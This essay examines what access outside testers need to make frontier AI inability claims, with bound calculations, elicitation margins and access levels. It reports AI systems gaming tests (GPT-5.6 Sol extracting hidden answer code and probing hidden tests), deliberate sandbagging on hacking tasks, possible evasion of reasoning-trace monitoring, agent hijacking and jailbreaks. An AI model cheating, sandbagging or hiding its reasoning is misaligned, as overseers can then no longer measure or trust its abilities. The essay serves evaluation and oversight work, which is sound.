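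Limits on logging need the most care, because AISI and Anthropic relied on records of past runs to work out what their agents had done. SC Media points out that a tester may discover months later that it set up an environment incorrectly, and will then need to know which runs the fault affected. A better rule would let the tester keep full transcripts while the developer records only which account used the model, when, and how much computing it used. This would make it harder for the developer to spot a dishonest tester, so the tester would have to monitor its own staff. The European Commission would have to do the same if it used its power to make a developer disable logging.

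### Do the costs justify withholding access?

Developers have three main objections to deeper access. Their staff have to prepare the versions, run them securely and supervise the testers. A long test can delay a release. Evaluators may also take what they learn to a competitor. According to The Straits Times, AI companies have raised this last concern about embedded evaluators in particular.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these problems but think developers can probably manage them with methods from other industries. To protect secrets, they suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, staff screening, escorts and rooms where outsiders can read documents but not take them away. To save staff time, they suggest common standards, which would leave less to negotiate, and one employee to coordinate each evaluation.

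Charnock and colleagues base this reply largely on analogies with other industries, citing sources such as guidance from bank and medicines regulators. These are good evidence that inspectors can work under such controls, but they don't show how well the controls would protect an AI model. The comparison works best for trade secrets, since auditors in other industries also see confidential information from competing companies. It is weaker for fine-tuning and helpful-only models. Fine-tuning can produce a model more dangerous than the original, whereas a bank examiner doesn't usually create something more dangerous than what the bank already had. Running an agent that may try to escape is also very different from reading documents in a locked room. Many of the precautions would take staff time, which would worsen the capacity problem at first.

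Charnock and colleagues also observe that companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires, and suggest that the benefits may therefore outweigh the drawbacks. This evidence comes from the AI industry, but mostly from short tests without access to the model's internals. The METR and Redwood pilot is better evidence about deeper access, though it involved only two researchers for three weeks.

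Developers also benefit from the staff time they spend on testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a method for hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites. Learning about such flaws gives a developer a commercial reason to cooperate, but that reason is weaker when a test might disprove the developer's inability claim.

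Outside testing may delay a release by less time than the testing takes. If it takes 20 business days and the developer needs 15 for its own final checks, running both at once delays the release by five days. Since the model may still change during testing, the developer could give testers a late checkpoint at the start and leave them a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

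The dispute over staff time is harder to settle because Charnock and colleagues do not measure how much time a coordinator or common standards would save. A regulator could ask developers to record the hours they spend on each kind of access. Letting an outsider query a helpful-only model that the developer already has for its own tests should take relatively little extra work, but building a secure fine-tuning service from scratch could take much longer.

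## What upper bounds testers can set without this access

Testers who cannot get a helpful-only model, earlier checkpoints or fine-tuning access can still test the version they have. A success proves ability, but a failure shows only that this version failed these tasks with these prompts and tools. To set an upper bound from a failure, testers have to calculate how much luck could have affected the result and allow for elicitation that nobody tried, which they can only estimate.

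### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails a task n times in a row. If each attempt independently had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of n failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, B, is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

B = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 failures B is about 3%, after ten it is about 26%, and after five about 45%.

Refusals are not attempts, so they don't count towards n. If the model refused 70 of 100 tasks and failed the other 30, the upper bound B rises to about 9.5%, and it applies only to tasks like the 30 it attempted.

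Repeating a task also gives less evidence than trying a different one. AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran each model five times per task in each test condition. With 20 tasks, this would give 100 attempts and a bound of 3%. But if a model either can or cannot solve a given task, the five runs mostly duplicate each other, so the tester has only about 20 independent results and the bound is 14%. The right figure is probably in between, so the tester should report the number of both tasks and attempts.

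A bound of 3% may also sound safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. If the true success rate were equal to that bound, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 5,840 failures in a row. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, that many attempts could take 584 billion tokens at AISI's limit of 100 million per attempt.

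Starting again may not be an attacker's best option, though. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a computer. A hacker might therefore do better with one very long attempt, which a bound from shorter attempts does not cover.

Testers can learn more from each failure by recording partial progress. The AI Security Institute recommends breaking hard tasks into smaller steps, so that testers can see how close a model is to a threshold. If one model always stops at step 5 of 32 and another always stops at step 31, both have the same B, but the second is much closer to being dangerous.

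For questions with short answers, testers benefit from seeing the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. They could then calculate directly, for example, that the model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering correctly. Without the probabilities, they would need about 30,000 wrong answers in a row to show that the chance was no higher than that.

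More attempts cannot make up for poor elicitation. If a model fails all of ten thousand attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 0.03%, but only for the prompts and tools the tester used.

### Deciding what counts as a success

These calculations assume that the tester knows which attempts succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

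METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same answers. The upper bound a regulator needs is the top of each interval, and the tops differ even more. Under METR's usual rule the top is 40 hours, or one working week. If METR leaves the cheating out, it is more than five years of full-time work. If cheating counts as success, there is no usable bound, because 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

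The scoring rule also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A developer could use that comparison to argue that Sol is no more dangerous than models already in use, but the argument would depend on the choice of scoring rule.

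METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model gets done. It is less suitable for setting an upper bound, because a model that cheats, like one that refuses, has not shown whether it could have solved the task properly. Excluding attempts that involve cheating is more accurate in principle, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes would overstate ordinary programming skill. For a claim about hacking, though, extracting hidden code is relevant evidence and should probably count.

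The best solution is to fix the flaws in the tasks and run them again. Clearer instructions might also help, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions may affect how often models cheat. In the meantime, a tester should publish the results under each rule, as METR did, though METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

### A margin for elicitation nobody tried

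Even a perfectly scored test measures only the elicitation the tester used. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which treats any one-time effort to elicit a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The tester therefore needs a margin M for what better prompts, tools or training might add:

U = B + M

If the model succeeded on some attempts, B is the upper end of the confidence interval for its success rate. A developer could then argue that the model lacks the capability only if U is below the danger threshold T. M estimates the part of the gap G that comes from weak testing effort.

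Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains. They reviewed published improvements to finished models, such as teaching a model to use a calculator or asking it to reason step by step, and converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C improves when someone adds a tool. If a model without the tool would need computing C′ to do as well, then

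Gain = C′ / C

Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. For example, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use several tools beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Any fine-tuning the improvements required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

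To use such a gain as M, a tester must convert it back into points on the test. If scores rise by 8 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, a fivefold gain adds about 5.6 points and a twentyfold gain about 10.4. This conversion can be badly wrong. Davidson and colleagues assumed a steady relationship like this and calculated a 1,200,000-fold gain on one mathematics benchmark, but they thought some of the estimates they made this way were implausibly high.

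A tester shouldn't apply the 2023 figures to a current model. Developers now build in many of these improvements, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use, so counting them again would overstate the margin. The figures also omit methods developed since the review, which would make the margin too small. Gains also varied widely between subjects. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text improved results on the hardest mathematics tests as much as using more than 67 times the compute, but only as much as using about five times the compute on easier ones.

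The results from McFadyen and colleagues are much more relevant to current models. The researchers tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, they allowed five million tokens per attempt, compared with a published limit of 64,000. They also let models summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and submit new answers after a failed attempt. These simple changes substantially improved scores in several fields, including cybersecurity.

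With large budgets, newer models usually scored higher, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Testing with a fixed budget may therefore understate capability more with each generation, and a margin based on last year's models would be too small. The study used only simple, general methods, so even its high-budget scores are not upper bounds on capability.

Some of the gain came from telling models whether their answers were correct. How realistic this is depends on the attack. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, but someone making a biological weapon may not. Testers should give the model the same feedback that the attacker they are worried about would get.

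Scaffolding matters too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a METR finding that, on some agentic tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds on five models using the same tasks, which is a good way to estimate M. If a tester has run a model only with an ordinary scaffold, it could add the difference between that scaffold and the best one to the model's score.

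### Borrowing the margin from open-weight models

A tester who can't fine-tune a closed model can measure the gain on an open-weight model instead. The tester would first run the same limited test on both models, then remove the open model's refusals, fine-tune it on the dangerous task and give it the best available tools. The increase in the open model's score is an estimate of M for the closed model.

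This works best if the two models are similar in size, training and starting score, but open models are usually behind the best closed ones. An improvement that takes one model from 40% to 50% might take another from zero to 1%, or from zero to 30%. The tester should use several open models of different sizes and check whether the gain grows with capability. If it does, the margin for the closed model should be larger than for any of the open ones.

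*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. It compares versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with and without safeguards, and in both families the gap in effective dangerous capability widens as the models get larger. The study calculates this capability by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions in related subjects. Larger models usually know more, so the gap would widen even if refusal rates did not change with size. A margin borrowed from an open model could still be too small for a closed model, which probably knows more. The study covers only two families, with fairly simple safeguards, so other models may differ.

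Alternatively, a tester can lower T instead of estimating M. Davidson and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this in 2023. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. A tester needs 29 straight failures on a task to show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below 10%. Five would show only that it is below 45%.

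Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds partly because developers have reasons to keep their best elicitation methods secret. A low threshold gives some protection against methods the tester doesn't know about. But without evidence about M, choosing how low to set it is mostly guesswork. If it is very low, even fairly weak models will fail, and a developer may argue for a higher one.

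The margin also has to cover improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation before the next test. Under the version of its policy that METR reviewed in late 2025, Anthropic considered a new full assessment once six months of improvements in these methods had accumulated. It used calendar time because it had no more precise measure. A regulator could ask for a margin that covers six months of expected progress and treat the inability claim as expired after that.

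### Why a borrowed margin doesn't rule out sandbagging

A margin from another model measures how much that model's score improves when testers help it, such as by giving it better tools. That improvement is unrelated to the gap between a sandbagging model's score and its actual ability, which depends on how low a score the model aims for.

Suppose better elicitation adds about 10 points to the scores of several open models. A closed model could solve 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, but deliberately solves only 12%. Ignoring sampling error, the tester adds 10 points, gets an upper bound of 22%, and concludes that the model is below the danger threshold of 25%. A large enough margin would have prevented this mistake, but the tester could not have known how large to make it. An upper bound that allowed for any amount of sandbagging would be 100%, which would not rule out any level of capability.

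More attempts don't help either. A model that deliberately fails 100 times gets the same 3% bound as one that cannot do the task. The formula assumes that each attempt is a fair trial of the model's ability, and sandbagging violates that assumption on every attempt.

Password-locked models can show whether a method would find hidden ability, but testers can't use them to set a margin for hidden ability in a real model, because the researchers choose how much ability to hide. To rule out sandbagging, a tester needs evidence about the model under test. Fine-tuning that model on the dangerous task provides the strongest evidence, and comparing checkpoints can help.

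Goemans and colleagues' template treats each claim as true or false, but they suggest that future safety cases could give each one a probability. For example, a tester might be 95% confident in the statistical bound, 90% confident that the margin is wide enough and 90% confident that the model isn't sandbagging. If these judgements are independent, the tester can be about 77% confident that all three hold. Running ten times as many attempts would lower B but wouldn't raise the 77%, because the doubts about elicitation and sandbagging would remain.

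### Other substitutes for deeper access

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. If they work reliably, they are the best substitute for a helpful-only model, because the tester can then count attempts instead of refusals. If a jailbreak reduces refusals from 70 to 10 out of 100, and the model fails every task it attempts, the upper bound on its success rate falls from 9.5% to about 3.3%. But classifiers may still block the answers, and a jailbreak doesn't guarantee that the model is doing its best. Charnock and colleagues note that prompting cannot efficiently cover everything a user might type, so the results depend heavily on the tester's methods.

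Comparing a new model with one already judged safe is a useful way to assess small updates. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. It judged the new model to be a low-risk improvement of that kind, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes and no important changes to its design or training incentives. The argument is reasonable because METR had examined the earlier model and looked for reasons the comparison might fail.

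Comparing a new model with a reference model can cancel out some of the effect of weak elicitation if the tester made the same mistakes with both. It works less well if the new model benefits more from good elicitation, as newer models usually did in the tests with large token budgets. The reference model also needs proper testing, but the EU code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lets a developer use a model released before the code's publication as a "safe reference model" without fully assessing it under the code. The developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A regulator who relies on such a comparison should ask which versions of the older model have been tested.

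The Emirati company G42 has a looser rule, according to METR. If a G42 model scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below a danger threshold, the company presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This comparison is fairly weak evidence of inability, because a model with lower benchmark scores can still be better at some skills. It is a sensible way to decide which models to test first.

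General benchmark trends are even weaker evidence. When METR could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, since full automation would require a very large jump. But OpenAI supplied the scores, and a trend cannot show whether a new model departs from it. Mythos Preview's hacking skills, for example, were about seven months ahead of trend. Trends are more useful for identifying surprising results that need another test.

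Reasoning traces can show that a low score is unreliable, for example if a model writes that it intends to fail. Clean traces are harder to interpret. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning and found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It says that a traditional test before release cannot determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

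A tester can also ask the developer for an attestation, a formal statement about tests that the tester hasn't seen. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. The attestation is some evidence, because OpenAI would have had to lie or stay silent if it knew of a clear contradiction. But many internal results could be compatible with METR's findings, and OpenAI's tests may have had the same weaknesses as METR's.

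The value of an attestation depends mostly on what the tester asks the developer. The tester could ask whether any version of the model, including helpful-only and fine-tuned ones, had ever scored above the danger threshold on similar tasks. It could also ask how many people had tried to raise the score, for how long, and with what methods. Even truthful answers would only show what the developer had tried, so the tester would still need a margin, though the attestation could help justify it.

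### What a tester could sign at each access level

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before. AL1 is mainly black-box, AL2 adds grey-box methods and AL3 adds white-box ones. They match the levels to the standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods in the EU code. The methods they list limit what a tester could conclude at each level, though they do not state those conclusions themselves.

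| Access | Main methods | Strongest claim a tester could sign | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below AL1 | The public product | The product did not complete these tasks in n attempts | Only that the tester ran and scored the test properly; this is not a claim about ability |
| AL1 | Helpful-only version, checkpoints, reasoning traces, classifiers off | Without refusals or filters, the model's success rate on these tasks is below U | The helpful-only version is as capable as the released one, the model tried, and M covers better prompts, tools and training |
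| AL2 | Also unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling controls and word probabilities | The model stays below the threshold even after training on good solutions to the dangerous task | The examples suited the model, it did not resist the training, and attackers do not have much better data |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and custom training objectives | No known method of prompting, training or altering the model raised it to the threshold | The tester applied the methods well, and unknown methods would add no more than the margin |

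AL1 is called "black-box" access, but it includes versions without safeguards and earlier checkpoints, two of the three kinds of access that help most with an inability claim. It also includes at least 20 business days of testing. A tester with only the public product, or with less than a week of testing, therefore falls below AL1 and can't sign a claim about ability.

Many evaluations fall between the access levels. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, the raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably with fewer safeguards. It does not list access to earlier checkpoints or fine-tuning. OpenAI also sent METR a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which probably helped METR draw out more of the model's ability. This is most of the model access in AL1, but METR still could not set a reliable bound because of the scoring problem, and more access to the model would not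 have fixed the flaws in the tasks.

Showing inability, as Clymer and colleagues define it, requires AL2, because one of their premises is that the model fails even after fine-tuning aimed at the proxy tasks. At AL1, a tester could support the claim only for attackers who can't fine-tune the model, and would rely on the margin to cover whatever else those attackers might do. This could be enough for a modest update to a closed model, roughly the case for which Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1. They suggest AL2 for models with significant jumps in capability, and think developers could clearly provide it today.

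They suggest AL3 for still larger jumps, especially when the decision to release depends on the results. By this reasoning, a developer that relies on an inability claim to release a much stronger model should offer AL3, because its decision depends on the results. In January 2026, however, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Asking for AL3 immediately would probably delay many releases, and AL2 with enough time and good examples would be a large improvement.

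A tester also has to be free to publish its conclusions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed METR's post about Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result of the review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A regulator should give less weight to favourable results if the developer could have blocked unfavourable ones.

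### Applying the method to AISI's Cooling Tower result

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, one of AISI's two simulated networks. This negative result was fairly typical in that the model was new, the test was long and expensive, and the model had only ten attempts.

Ten failures in ten attempts give an upper bound of 26% on the model's success rate per attempt, if the attempts were independent and the model did not refuse. Refusals probably weren't the main problem, because the same copy completed AISI's other network, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. But a 26% bound would do little to reassure a company, because an attacker with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

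Suppose a regulator considered a 10% success rate dangerous. Supporting a claim of inability would take 29 failures even with no margin for better elicitation, so AISI's result would not be enough. With a modest margin of 5 points, B would have to be below 5%, which takes 59 failures. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, so 59 attempts would use up to 5.9 billion tokens. A well-funded institute could probably afford this for one important claim, but not for every model and network.

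A five-point margin might also be too small. Mythos Preview was new at the time, and AISI's later work found that newer models benefit most from larger token budgets. AISI could have estimated the margin better by running the model with several budgets and checking whether it was still making progress when the tokens ran out. If progress had stopped well before the limit, a small margin would have been easier to defend.

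The model's success on The Last Ones shows that it was not hiding all of its ability to attack networks, but it could still have sandbagged on Cooling Tower. AISI's test model Oak sandbagged on hacking exercises while performing normally elsewhere. Sandbagging on Cooling Tower seems unlikely, and reading the transcripts might make it seem less likely still. Ruling it out would take fine-tuning on similar networks (AL2).

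The result also applied only to the copy that AISI tested. McFadyen and colleagues confirm that a newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both networks. It completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which is above the 26% bound for the April copy. The difference might seem to show that the model had improved, but luck could also explain it. If both copies were equally good, Fisher's exact test puts the chance of all three successes going to the same copy at about 21%:

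p = 2 × 120 / 1,140 ≈ 0.21

The April copy may therefore have had a success rate of around 15% and failed all ten attempts by chance, which would happen about one time in five.

From this evidence, AISI could have signed a statement that the April copy failed ten times and that, if it was trying, its success rate with AISI's prompts, tools and token limit was probably below 26%. To sign a statement that Mythos Preview was unable to take over the network, AISI would have needed many more attempts on the version planned for release, preferably without refusal training, and another round of tests after fine-tuning.
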